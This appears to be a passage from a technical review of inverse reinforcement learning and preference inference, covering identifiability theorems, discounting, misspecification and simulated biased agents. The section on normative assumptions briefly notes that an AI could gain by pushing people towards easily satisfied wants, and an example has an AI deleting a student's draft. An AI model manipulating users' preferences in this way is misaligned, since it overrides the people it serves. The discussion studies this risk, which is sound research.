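These results depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which a single symbol stands for the sensible explanation, making it the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof covers languages in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign or finding the largest of several numbers, have short programs. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, so this is a gap in the argument. The gap doesn't help an AI much, however, because the designer of the special language would already have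 to know the sensible explanation.

Other versions of simplicity have similar problems. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones does not rule out the three bad explanations. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex does rule them out, but it allows mixtures, such as an explanation in which a person acts by rote in half of all situations and is perfectly rational in the rest.

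### Behaviour, algorithm and meaning

Knowing more than the agent's policy would seem to make it possible to infer its goals. An observer might also know the agent's algorithm, the steps that turn what it perceives into what it does. The observer might even know what the parts of the algorithm mean, for instance that one holds beliefs, another holds preferences and another selects actions.

These kinds of knowledge don't line up exactly with Marr's levels. A policy is only a record of behaviour, which Marr replaced with the computation. Marr's algorithmic level includes representations as well as steps, and calling something a representation implies that it stands for something. An observer who knew every step but had no labels for the parts would not yet have a full algorithmic-level description or a computational-level one.

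Engineers often have to guess an algorithm from behaviour. Simplicity is a good guide to the algorithm but a poor guide to what its parts mean. Suppose an agent's parts really are beliefs, preferences and an action selector. An observer could swap the labels on the beliefs and the preferences without changing anything the agent does. The observer could also label almost the whole algorithm the action selector, leaving the preferences as a part that only passes signals along. This second labelling is the rote explanation again, and it is simpler than the correct one because it doesn't have to specify where each part begins and ends.

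Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a poker game. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two missing tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win money, and have worked out from the cards that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that he has them. The two reward functions are exact opposites, and both explain the call.

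An observer who read Alice's algorithm might learn what she believes about her chance of winning, but that would not establish whether she wants to win. In one version, she estimates her chance from the cards and calls if it is above a half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. The observer could tell which version she uses, provided that the variable named as her chance of winning really represents it. They could test that by checking whether the number rises when her cards improve. Even then, a player who calls when she expects to win may want to win, or she may be an anti-rational player who wants to lose. In practice, people would watch Alice in other situations, such as when she already knew Bob's cards, but their conclusions would still rest on assumptions about how rational she is.

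The algorithm may also have no part that deserves to be called the preferences. Suppose a robot's program has four settings, and an onlooker calculates the robot's preferences as some function of all four. The program itself never does this calculation, so searching it would not reveal the preferences, just as opening Marr's cash register would not reveal fairness.

One answer to this objection is that every description depends on an observer, including the claim that a program has modules, so preferences are no different. Even if this is right, the practical difficulty remains, because two observers can agree about all four settings and still use different functions, and nothing in the program determines which is correct. If preferences are interpretations of this kind, they belong at the computational level, and a more detailed process model helps an AI only by ruling out some interpretations.

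### Normative assumptions

People constantly infer each other's goals with the help of shared normative assumptions, even though the theorem applies to them too. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore do not conclude that inferring goals is hopeless.

Some of these assumptions are modest. Assuming that people choose what they like more often than what they dislike rules out the anti-rational cake hater. Assuming that people care about at least some of what they do rules out the person who does everything by rote. Neither assumption rules out the explanation that people are perfectly rational, which implies that everyone who misses a train wanted to miss it. Ruling that out requires an assumption about what mistakes look like. Even if a process model can't solve the problem alone, it can supply this assumption, for instance by describing how people misjudge the time they need to reach a station.

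Asking people which of their actions are mistakes is not straightforward. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate expected utility theory. The participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. An AI that took its normative assumptions from people would have to decide whose to take, and whether to ask people before or after they had heard such arguments.

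The assumptions matter even more if the AI can influence the person. A manipulative advertisement may lead someone to buy a product, and a naive system would conclude that they like it. The person's policy includes how they respond to the advertisement, so it fits both a buyer who likes the product and one whose judgement the advertisement overrode. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an AI can gain, by its own estimate, from pushing people towards wants that are easy to satisfy, even if it gives only a small probability to those wants being genuine.

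### Resource rationality as the missing assumption

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that resource rationality could provide the missing assumption. The AI would start with a prior over planners, based on how much computation people can do and how complicated their mental representations can be. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write only that this "may avoid" the problem and offer no proof.

In the cake example, assuming resource rationality rules out the anti-rational explanation, since searching for the worst option is a poor use of scarce thinking time. The rote explanation is harder to rule out. Someone who cares about nothing has no reason to think, so resource rationality predicts that they will act by rote. But such a person would not bother to compare mortgages or learn the violin, so behaviour that clearly takes effort is evidence against indifference.

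A prior that favours planners who use limited resources well doesn't rule out the perfectly rational explanation, because a person whose reward is 1 for whatever they do next needs hardly any planning. To rule this case out, the AI needs a prior over reward functions as well as planners. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a shopper buys ten apples and then two oranges, and a degenerate utility function gives a value of 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases. They suggest that utility functions too difficult for a person to work with should count as less plausible. But a reward function that copies the person's own policy isn't too difficult, because the person already carries out that policy.

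Armstrong and Mindermann had raised two doubts about this approach before Zhi-Xuan and colleagues proposed it. They accept that many biases might turn out to be efficient in some ancestral environment, and that this could in theory provide a prior over planners, but they think the prior would be extremely difficult to work out in practice. They also object that the approach assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they consider plainly false. For example, a craving for sugar may have been an efficient way to survive when food was scarce. An AI that explained the craving as good planning might conclude that someone who wants to lose weight wants as many calories as possible.

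The objection about evolution is strongest for cravings and other inherited tendencies. It is weaker for learned strategies, because learning can adapt them to what the person finds rewarding. The objection about difficulty still applies to a general model of a person.

Even so, resource rationality, unlike simplicity, gives more weight to decisions people make after longer deliberation, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out. If someone refuses cake after a minute's thought but takes a slice while on the telephone, the refusal is better evidence of what they want. Noisy rationality with a single β would count both choices equally. It is plausible that careful choices reveal more about what a person wants, but this is a normative assumption. By making it, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are proposing the kind of solution that Armstrong and Mindermann called for.

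### The unused gym membership

Even if an AI had the right planner, it might still learn too little about the rewards to give good advice. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove this in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* for people who discount the future in a way that makes them change their minds.

Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes exponential discounting, which multiplies the weight of a reward by the same factor γ for each step of delay. Experiments suggest that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. It gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where k sets how steeply the weight falls. Exponential discounting is the only kind under which a person's preferences between two plans never change just because time has passed.

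Skalse and Abate give the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards 30, while going home has a reward of 0. With k = 1, the person values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 before joining, so they prefer it to going home. Once they have joined, they value exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they prefer to go home.

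The person's behaviour depends on how they handle this conflict. A resolute person sticks to the original plan by joining and exercising. A naive person joins, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees that they would go home, so they never join. All three have the same rewards and discounting, and differ only in the planner.

Now suppose the AI knows that the person is naive, that k = 1, and that their choices are noisily rational with β = 1. The table compares Skalse and Abate's rewards with a quite different set that leads to identical behaviour.

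| | Exercise pays off later | Exercise hurts later |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a membership | −1 | 1 |
| Exercising | −16 | 2 |
| Later effect of exercise | 30 | −6 |
| Going home | 0 | 0 |

The person in the right-hand column likes being a member, finds exercise mildly pleasant and suffers for it afterwards. For this person too, joining is worth 1 more than going home, and exercising, at 2 − 6/2 = −1, is worth 1 less than not exercising. Both people therefore join with probability 0.73 and, once they have joined, exercise with probability 0.27. An observer who watched them make these choices forever could not tell them apart. But an AI that gave present and future equal weight would urge the person in the left-hand column to exercise, for a total of 13, and advise the person in the right-hand column to keep the membership and stay at home.

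The problem extends beyond gyms. Skalse and Abate show that any reward function has a misleading counterpart of this kind in nearly every environment that eventually ends, if the person and the AI's planner differ in how much weight they give to the next step relative to the present one. An AI trying to correct someone's short-sightedness would differ from them in this way.

This ambiguity is milder than the one in the cake example because a different choice can resolve it. If the person were offered the later effect of exercise on its own, their response would show whether it was worth 30 or −6 to them. In contrast, the cake lover and the anti-rational cake hater would respond identically to every such offer.

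### When the model of the person is wrong

Real AI systems do not have the right planner, so it matters how much harm a wrong one does. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the standard models can tolerate when data are unlimited. They used two standards of success. An AI meets the lower standard if the reward function it infers leads to the right behaviour in the environment where it watched the person, and the higher standard if that function also ranks all the worse ways of behaving correctly.

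If the AI assumes that people choose optimally, any error a person makes can mislead it about their goals. An AI that assumes noisy rationality can tolerate many more errors. It meets the lower standard whenever the person takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best action more often than any other. The driver who imagines one journey and then takes the bridge on seven trips out of ten satisfies this condition, so the AI would correctly learn that the bridge is the better route. The person who takes the first drink in view satisfies it only if the better drink is usually in front.

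The higher standard is far stricter, since it requires the person to be exactly noisily rational and the AI to be wrong about nothing except β. The theorem allows only one β for all situations, so it doesn't cover someone who thinks harder about some decisions than others. Resource rationality predicts that people will do this, because some decisions have higher stakes. An AI that gets the order of the options wrong can still recommend the best one, but it may choose badly when that option is unavailable.

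For nearly all natural models of behaviour, neither guarantee holds if the model is wrong about the person's discount rate or about how the environment responds to actions. This surprised Skalse and Abate, since researchers usually pick the discount rate somewhat arbitrarily. But their standards require exact agreement, and they expected an almost correct discount rate to lead to almost correct behaviour. They have since become more pessimistic about small errors in general. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they measured how large the errors could be and concluded that a very slight fault in the model can lead to a very large error in the inferred rewards.

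Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more hopeful in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they begin with a discouraging result of their own. They measure the error in the model of the person by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person's real behaviour, which is 0 when the model gives every action the right probability and grows as the probabilities differ more. They measure the error in the inferred rewards by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters.

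The discouraging result applies when actions vary continuously, like the position of a dial. For any model and any set of recorded actions, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose rewards the AI will infer with a squared error more than half the largest possible. Imagine someone whose favourite setting on the dial is close to 0, but who is also strangely attracted to a very narrow range around 0.8. If the AI sees them choose 0.8, it will conclude that they like high settings. Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice, because the strange attraction has to be exactly where the data are.

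Their hopeful result excludes people like this. It assumes that the person's choices respond smoothly to rewards. Roughly, if raising a reward makes an action less likely, raising it further must not make the action more likely again. (In mathematical terms, both the real and the assumed policies must be strongly log-concave in the reward parameters.) Then

expected squared error in the rewards ≤ (2/c) × average divergence of the model.

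The constant c measures how strongly choices respond to rewards, and the average covers the situations the person encounters. Halving the divergence halves the bound, so better models of people steadily lower it. For a noisily rational choice between tea and coffee, with β = 1 and a difference in reward of at most 1, c is about 0.2. If the real person meets the condition with the same c, a divergence of 0.01 keeps the expected squared error below about 0.1.

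The bound does not cover the half-awake person who takes whichever drink is in front, because their choices don't respond to the rewards and so no positive c works. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data determine a single set of parameters, which removes the identifiability problem. The guarantee therefore applies to people whose choices carry information about what they want, and the AI has to know beforehand that it is dealing with such a person.

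Even where it applies, the bound can be too loose to be useful. Hong and colleagues derive a version for short-sighted people. With four possible actions, rewards no larger than 1, and discount factors of 0.8 for the person and 0.9 for the model, the formula limits the divergence to 40, which allows the model to be almost arbitrarily wrong. The bound guarantees that the error disappears as the model approaches the truth, but not that a plausible model is close enough.

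Hong and colleagues' tests were more encouraging than the formula. In small grid worlds, simulated people either underestimated how often they would slip or cared too little about the future, and the error in the inferred rewards grew less than proportionally with the divergence. The same was true in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the AI had to infer where a pilot was trying to land. The researchers also recorded ten real people playing the game, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted the AI's model from near-perfect play towards the players' behaviour, the AI's estimate of the landing site steadily improved.

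This last test was fairly easy. The unknown reward was a single number, the position of the landing pad, and the researchers combined all ten players into one policy. They also improved the model by mixing in more and more of the players' behaviour. The test does not show what happens if a psychologist's improved model is right about gravity but wrong about something else.

Hong and colleagues consider only a narrow set of rewards, while Skalse and Abate allow any reward function, and this may also explain much of the difference between their results. Skalse and Abate note that some of their negative results disappear when the AI can rule out most reward functions in advance. For example, if only one event has any reward, a mistaken discount rate no longer affects which behaviour is best. An AI that only has to find a landing pad can therefore work with a cruder model of the person than an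 AI that has to learn what somebody wants from life.

An AI can also be wrong about which options a person considered. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020), a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging because they never notice the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

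Freedman and colleagues prove that mistakes of this kind cancel out on average if the person would choose the same item from either set of options, and if the robot is as likely to think the person considered too few options as too many. Neither condition holds for the peanuts. The shopper would have bought the cheaper packet if they had seen it, and a robot that knows what is on every shelf will usually overestimate how much a shopper noticed. In the worst cases that Freedman and colleagues found, the robot came to believe the opposite of the truth. A description of the shopping problem leaves out what the person noticed, which is a fact about the decision process.

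### People who are still learning, and people who make different mistakes

Someone new to a film service may watch several genres before discovering that they enjoy thrillers most. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that what an AI can infer from such a person's behaviour depends on how the person learns.

Suppose first that the AI knows only that the person's average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero. The AI can then do almost as well as the person by assuming that their latest choice is the best one. If rewards range from 0 to 1, its total loss over any period exceeds theirs by at most 1. But it cannot learn how much they value the other options. A viewer who watches only thrillers may find every other genre worthless, or may enjoy every genre equally and have no reason to switch. If thrillers become unavailable, the AI cannot tell what to suggest instead.

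The AI can learn more from someone who keeps making mistakes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also consider a person who is noisily rational about their current estimates of the rewards, which gradually approach the true values. The AI counts how often the person chooses each option and uses the noisy-rationality formula in reverse to infer the rewards, as the observer of the airport driver did. If the person learns fast enough, the AI's average error tends to zero, because the early choices make up a shrinking share of the total.

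The method requires that the noise have exactly the assumed form and that the AI know β. As with that driver, extra time to think would look like a stronger preference. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their noisily rational learner does not capture people's limited capacity and leave more realistic learners to future work.

Other researchers try to do without a model of the noise. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) consider several people who share a goal but are all imperfect at reaching it. The AI needs only an upper limit on how far each person's behaviour falls short of the best. It discards every reward function under which anyone would exceed their limit. Adding another person can shrink the remaining set but not enlarge it.

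If one of the people is nearly optimal, the remaining reward functions are nearly right. Kim and colleagues also prove that a group of mediocre performers can be enough if their mistakes differ in ways that together rule out every seriously wrong reward function.

They tested this in a grid world with twenty portals between squares, where each simulated demonstrator knew about only one portal. They scored each method by how far the truly best behaviour fell short of optimal under the rewards the method had inferred, so a perfect score was 0. As the number of demonstrators rose from one to twenty, the new method's score fell from 0.389 to 0.043. A standard method based on noisy rationality hardly improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it treated the routes that most demonstrators took as the routes they wanted. In a second test, a small language model learned from five demonstrators who could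 each use only one of five arithmetic tools. With the new method, the model preferred a perfect answer to a nearly perfect one about 70% of the time, compared with 32% with the standard method.

This is good evidence that an AI can sometimes manage without a process model, because the method uses no information about how the demonstrators think, only about how well they perform. But the method requires limits on their performance. When these are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest that developers start with generous limits and tighten them while monitoring the results. The claim that someone falls at most 10% short of what they really want is a normative assumption, and the theorem about cake implies that their behaviour alone cannot confirm it.

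The AI also needs a way to choose among the remaining reward functions. A function that values everything equally is always among them, because all behaviour is equally good under it, as with the indifferent cake eater. Kim and colleagues exclude it by choosing the reward function under which the demonstrators most outperform a baseline behaviour known to be worse. They also rely on the demonstrators making different mistakes. If everyone overlooks the same cheap peanuts, observing more shoppers will not reveal that they would have preferred the peanuts.

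## Simulated people with known biases

A method for inferring what people want is hard to test on people, because nobody has the right answers to check it against. An experimenter could ask volunteers what they want, but would have to decide which biases had affected their reports. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) add in *Human irrationality* that experimenters cannot choose a volunteer's biases. People have a mixture of them, including some that psychologists have not yet discovered.

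Researchers therefore simulate people. They choose a reward function and a bias, calculate how someone with both would act, and give the actions to a program that has to recover the reward function. Because they know the true reward function, they can measure the program's error exactly. They can also run the program twice on the same actions, once with the right model of the person and once with a wrong one, so that any difference in the error comes from the model.

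### Temptation on the way to lunch

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman simulated people who have false beliefs and who abandon their plans when a temptation is near. They worried that an observer who treats such behaviour as noise could predict someone's actions well and still be wrong about what that person wants. A model that predicts that a smoker will smoke every day is usually right, but it may miss that the smoker wants to quit.

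Their simulated person is noisily rational. In state s, the probability of action a is

P(a | s, d) ∝ exp(β × EU(s, a, d)),

where EU is expected utility and d is how many steps in the future the person imagines taking the action. For an action the person is taking now, d = 0. Expected utility adds the discounted reward for the action to whatever the person expects afterwards:

EU(s, a, d) = R(s, a) / (1 + kd) + E[ EU(s′, a′, d + 1) ].

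Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the next action. The first term uses the hyperbolic discounting from the gym example, with the same k.

The second term depends on how the person predicts a′, which is the only difference between the naive and sophisticated people in the gym example. The naive person uses P(a′ | s′, d + 1), which keeps today's weights, and the sophisticated person uses P(a′ | s′, 0), the rule they will actually follow.

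To allow for false beliefs, Evans and colleagues replace the known state with a probability for each possible state s. After an observation o, the person updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, p(s | o) ∝ p(o | s) × p(s). Someone who wrongly believes a restaurant is open can then plan sensibly and still walk there.

The observer infers five quantities from a person's actions: the reward function, the starting beliefs, k, β, and a type, which is whether the person discounts at all and, if so, whether they are naive or sophisticated. The program tries every combination on a grid of values and raises the probability of those that predict the observed actions well.

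The main example is a walk to lunch in a neighbourhood with two branches of a donut shop, a vegetarian café and a noodle shop. The shortest path to the café passes the second donut shop. Alice takes that path, turns off just before the café and eats donuts. Her route is inefficient whichever food she prefers, because the first donut shop is closer to where she starts. Beth takes a longer path that avoids the second donut shop, and eats at the café.

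Alice and Beth could have the same preferences, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose donuts give a reward of 6 on arrival, lunch at the café gives a reward of 14 one step after arrival, and k = 1. The nearer donut shop is 5 steps from the start and the other is 6. The reward from the café comes after 9 steps by the short path and 11 by the long one.

| Option | Value at the start | Value one step from the second donut shop |
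|---|---|---|
| Nearer donut shop | 6/6 = 1.00 | (left behind) |
| Second donut shop | 6/7 = 0.86 | 6/2 = 3.00 |
| Café by the short path | 14/10 = 1.40 | 14/5 = 2.80 |
| Café by the long path | 14/12 = 1.17 | (left behind) |

Alice is naive. At the start, the short path to the café looks best, and she expects to follow it to the end. Five steps later, she values the donuts more than the café, so she stops for them. Beth is sophisticated. She foresees that she would stop for donuts on the short path, and they are worth only 0.86 to her at the start, so she takes the long path.

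The routes also limit the possible rewards. If the café were worth less than 10, Alice would have gone to the nearer donut shop, and if it were worth more than 15, she would have walked past the donuts. An observer who knew that Alice was naive could therefore infer from one walk that the café's value was between 10 and 15. Beth would have taken her detour only if the café were worth between 12 and 15.

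But the narrow range also counts against temptation as an explanation. When the observer knows nothing about the person beforehand, Evans and colleagues' model favors false beliefs and ordinary preferences, because they fit the walks under a wider range of rewards. Alice may not have known that the nearer donut shop was open, or she may like the second one better. Beth may have been heading for the noodle shop without knowing it had closed.

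Observing more walks helps to separate the explanations. In another example, the same person goes to the donut shop for lunch twice and once takes a detour like Beth's to the café. If an observer ignored the routes and counted only the choices, the formula from the tea example would give a probability of 0.73 that the person prefers donuts. Evans and colleagues' model gives a probability of 0.59 (plus or minus 0.05) that the person prefers the café. Someone who preferred donuts would have had little reason to take the detour to a vegetarian lunch, while someone who prefers the café but is easily tempted could have made all three trips. The probability is higher if the observer starts out more doubtful that people's choices are very noisy.

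A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts. It has to treat the detour as noise, which makes its predictions of later lunches vague.

The richer model mainly helps here by avoiding a mistaken conclusion. Its probability of 0.59 is still close to a coin toss, so it supports the opposite conclusion only weakly. The example also has no hidden right answer. Evans and colleagues compared the model with the judgements of volunteers, a slight majority of whom also chose the café.

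### Eight changes to the Bellman equation

Chan and colleagues covered more biases and scored their program against the true rewards. They started from the Bellman equation, which defines the best possible sequence of choices:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [ r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ].

V(s) is the value of being in state s. For each action a, the equation averages the reward for reaching the next state s′ plus the discounted value of being there, weighting each possible s′ by its probability. Then maxₐ takes the highest of these averages. Because V appears on both sides, a computer starts with a guess and applies the equation repeatedly until the values stop changing.

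Changing one part of the equation at a time produces eight kinds of biased person.

| Part changed | Bias | What the simulated person does |
|---|---|---|
| max | Noisy rationality | Usually takes the best action, but sometimes slips |
| P | Illusion of control | Misjudges how predictable outcomes are |
| P | Optimism or pessimism | Overrates the chance of good outcomes, or of bad ones |
| r | Prospect bias | Responds less than proportionally to large gains and losses, and weighs losses differently |
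| The sum of rewards | Extremal bias | Cares about the best moment and not the total |
| γ | Myopic discounting | Gives too little weight to the future |
| Number of repetitions | Short horizon | Looks only a fixed number of steps ahead |
| Form of the discounting | Hyperbolic discounting | Discounts the near future steeply and the far future gently |

Chan and colleagues tested these simulated people in 20 small random environments, each with ten states and two actions. In three of the states, the reward could take any of four values, which gave 4³ = 64 candidate reward functions. The program calculated the exact Bayesian probability of each candidate from up to 30 observed actions. Its score was the log loss, −log P(true reward function), so lower was better. A program that did not use the observed actions would give each candidate a probability of 1/64.

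The researchers first found, to their surprise, that when the program had the right model of the person, every bias except prospect bias could reveal more about the reward than rational behaviour did. Each bias helped only at some strengths, and many others, especially the extremes, made inference harder. The statistical comparison used each bias at its most informative strength, so it shows that a bias can help, not that a typical person's bias does. Some of the helpful settings also don't resemble the bias they are meant to represent. The most informative "illusion of control" setting, for example, simulated a person who thought outcomes were almost completely random.

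Biases can help an observer infer a person's rewards, because a rational person often acts the same way under many reward functions. Suppose tea is worth 1, 2 or 3 more than coffee. A rational person always takes tea in all three cases. A noisily rational person with β = 1 takes it about 73%, 88% or 95% of the time, so how often they choose coffee shows how strong the preference is. Chan and colleagues prove that in a choice like this, rational behaviour can reveal nothing about the size of the reward, while the noisily rational policy reveals it exactly. But as with the airport driver, the observer has to know β.

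A driving simulation gave a less artificial example. A car had to merge into a lane with two slower cars, and the four candidate reward functions differed in how much the driver cared about speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, and the program gave the true one a probability of about a quarter, no better than guessing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead and cared a lot about speed tried to overtake by leaving the road. With this shorter horizon, the probability of the true reward function rose to about a half. Both probabilities are geometric averages.

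Chan and colleagues' second result is that a program with the wrong model of a person can give worse answers than if it had never observed the person's behaviour. Their program assumed noisy rationality whatever the person's real bias. One small grid has a reward at the top and another at the bottom, and a short-sighted person sees only the bottom one and walks towards it. A program that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the top reward cannot be much larger. If it is much larger, a program that had learned nothing would not have ruled that out.

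Getting only the type of bias right was often enough to avoid this. A program that modeled people as short-sighted, but to the wrong degree, usually still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. It also did better when it modeled a fixed horizon as steep discounting, or the reverse. This is encouraging because an AI's model of its user is more likely to include short-sightedness than to get its exact degree right. But Chan and colleagues note that a program needs a precise model to extract the extra information that biases can carry. All of this inference was also easier than it would be in life, since the program had only a few candidate reward functions to choose from.

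### Learning the bias from examples

A designer who picks a bias in advance may pick the wrong one. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An AI that knows people underestimate how long tasks take would infer that the student wanted to finish on time. An AI that knows only about hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so the student can write it again.

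Shah and colleagues tried to have a program learn the planner from data. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out doing this without assumptions, so Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the program knows the person's rewards in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

Their planner was a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate repeated applications of the Bellman equation. The program can calculate how a small change to any part of the network, or to the rewards, would change the predicted actions. It can therefore adjust either the network or the rewards, while keeping the other fixed, until the predictions match what the person did. When the rewards for 7,000 tasks were known, the program used those tasks to adjust the network, then kept the network fixed and inferred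 the rewards for 1,000 more. When no rewards were known, it first trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

The simulated people moved around a grid of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards. There were six kinds: optimal, naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, and either overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each kind also had a noisy version, making twelve people in all. The score was the percentage of the possible reward that a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred reward function. The table gives the average score over all twelve people and the individual scores for four.

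| Model of the person | Average | Optimal | Naive | Noisy optimal | Noisy naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, some rewards known | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.1 | 91.4 | 98.5 |
| Learned, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4 | 88.5 | 87.5 | 91.3 | 75.8 |
| Assumed noisily rational | 79.7 | 73.9 | 74.4 | 90.7 | 77.3 |
| Assumed optimal | 67.0 | 87.3 | 86.4 | 8.5 | 52.8 |
| Assumed optimal, exact calculation | 71.9 | 98.1 | 96.1 | 8.7 | 47.7 |

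On average, learning the planner beat assuming one. The first four rows all use the neural network, which only approximates good planning, and the last row shows how much that approximation lowers the score. For an optimal person, exact calculation scored 98.1%, about 11 points more than learning from known rewards. Shah and colleagues concluded that learning a bias raised scores by less than the approximation lowered them. That holds for the people without noise, but exact calculation failed badly on some of the noisy ones.

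The exact calculation also scored 96.1% for the naive person, although it assumed the person had no bias. A program can do well in these grids by finding the most rewarding square, and someone with a mild bias usually still ends up there. Chan and colleagues' log loss is more demanding because it scores the probability of the entire reward function. Part of the disagreement about how much biases matter may therefore come from what each study measured. Chan and colleagues mention the brittleness of the neural network as a different reason for the small benefit Shah and colleagues found.

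A side result from Shah and colleagues clearly shows the gap between predicting people and understanding them. They reran the second learning method without first training the network to imitate an optimal planner. In new grids, this version predicted the optimal person's moves with 72.4% accuracy, compared with 63.6% for the full method. Yet the rewards it inferred were worth only 2.6% of the possible total. Because nothing tied the planner to sensible behaviour, the program had found a planner and a reward function that together fitted the data but were both wrong, which the theorem about cake shows is possible.

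The main successor to this work, *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), uses no planner. It trains a program to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples of behaviour paired with known rewards. On Shah and colleagues' grids, the program came close to the maximum for every simulated person, and matched or beat the planner learned from known rewards each time.

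It also worked for a simulated robot arm that gestured towards a goal without ever picking anything up. On a scale where 0 is the object's starting distance and 1 is the goal, a robot that pursued the inferred rewards scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for one that had the true rewards. Robots that imitated the gestures scored 0 or less. In another test, the arm reached for a point on the opposite side of the table from its goal, much like the anti-rational cake hater. The program could still infer the rewards because the known rewards in its training data showed how the behaviour related to the goal. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with enough data, and under some technical conditions, such a program does as well as the behaviour allows.

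If this worked for people, an AI would not need an explicit model of them at any of Marr's levels. But the program needs known rewards, and the people it serves must behave like those in its training data. In the robot tests it usually had 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each. With real people, somebody would have to find out what each person wanted in order to supply the labels, and this difficulty is why researchers turned to simulated people. An experimenter could pay volunteers to pursue assigned goals, but would then have to assume that they plan the same way for their own goals.

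### What the experimenter supplies

Every simulated person so far has a bias that an experimenter chose and wrote down as an equation. Success in these experiments shows that a program can recover rewards when it has that equation, something close to it, or labelled examples generated from it, but not that the equation describes any real person. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that earlier models of biased people also keep the person's policy fixed over time, whereas a real Alice might learn to take another street after a few lunches.

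A real observer may not know the person's circumstances either. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, show how much this matters. A diner might return to restaurants they remember as good. At one restaurant half the meals are good, but the diner also remembers one in five of the bad meals as good, so they come to believe that 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 60% of the meals there are good. An unbiased diner would make the same choices in a town where the meals really were that much better. If the two diners start with the same beliefs and choose by the same rule, an observer who sees only their choices can only guess which one they are watching.

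The observer can do more if the bias depends on what the person already believes. With confirmation bias, people discount bad results more heavily the more confident they are. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer can detect a strong form of this bias by making the person's chosen option fail many times in a row. An unbiased person gives up on the option, while a biased person who was confident enough at the start keeps choosing it. Nobody yet knows whether watching alone could reveal this bias. An assistant running the test would have to make the user's choices fail on purpose, which limits its appeal.

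Economists who study recorded choices have a related problem. In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025) consider sophisticated people for whom a reward t steps away has weight b × δᵗ. The factor δ is ordinary discounting, and b is an extra penalty on every delayed reward. For any values of b and δ, some reward function reproduces the choices exactly. To narrow the possibilities, the analyst needs situations that are equally rewarding now but lead to different futures.

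Even then, the data usually determine the product of b and δ much better than either factor. A person with b = 0.7 and δ = 0.9 and one with b = 0.9 and δ = 0.7 both give the next step a weight of 0.63, although the first has a serious problem with temptation and the second is mostly impatient. Abbring and colleagues suggest looking directly for people who reverse their preferences as a reward gets closer, or who choose to restrict their own later options. Beth's detour is evidence of the second kind.

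### Which level does a bias belong to?

The Alignment Forum post *What are biases anyway* points out that the word "bias" covers very different types of mathematical objects. In Evans and colleagues' model, a change in k alters what a person computes. Someone with a large k is solving a problem in which later rewards count for less. This description belongs at the computational level because it doesn't mention any steps of thought. Naivety concerns how the person plans. Alice and Beth have the same rewards and the same k, but they use different rules to predict their own later choices, which is closer to a difference in algorithm.

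The boundary is not sharp. One could also say that Alice has a false belief about her future self, just as Beth might have had one about the noodle shop, which would make Alice's mistake part of the problem as she sees it. Looking only a few steps ahead is similarly ambiguous. In Chan and colleagues' simulations it is a limit on calculation, because the person applies the Bellman equation only a fixed number of times. Skalse and Abate describe the same limit as a discount function that gives full weight to rewards within n steps and none to later ones. For someone who plans afresh at every step, the two descriptions predict the same choices.

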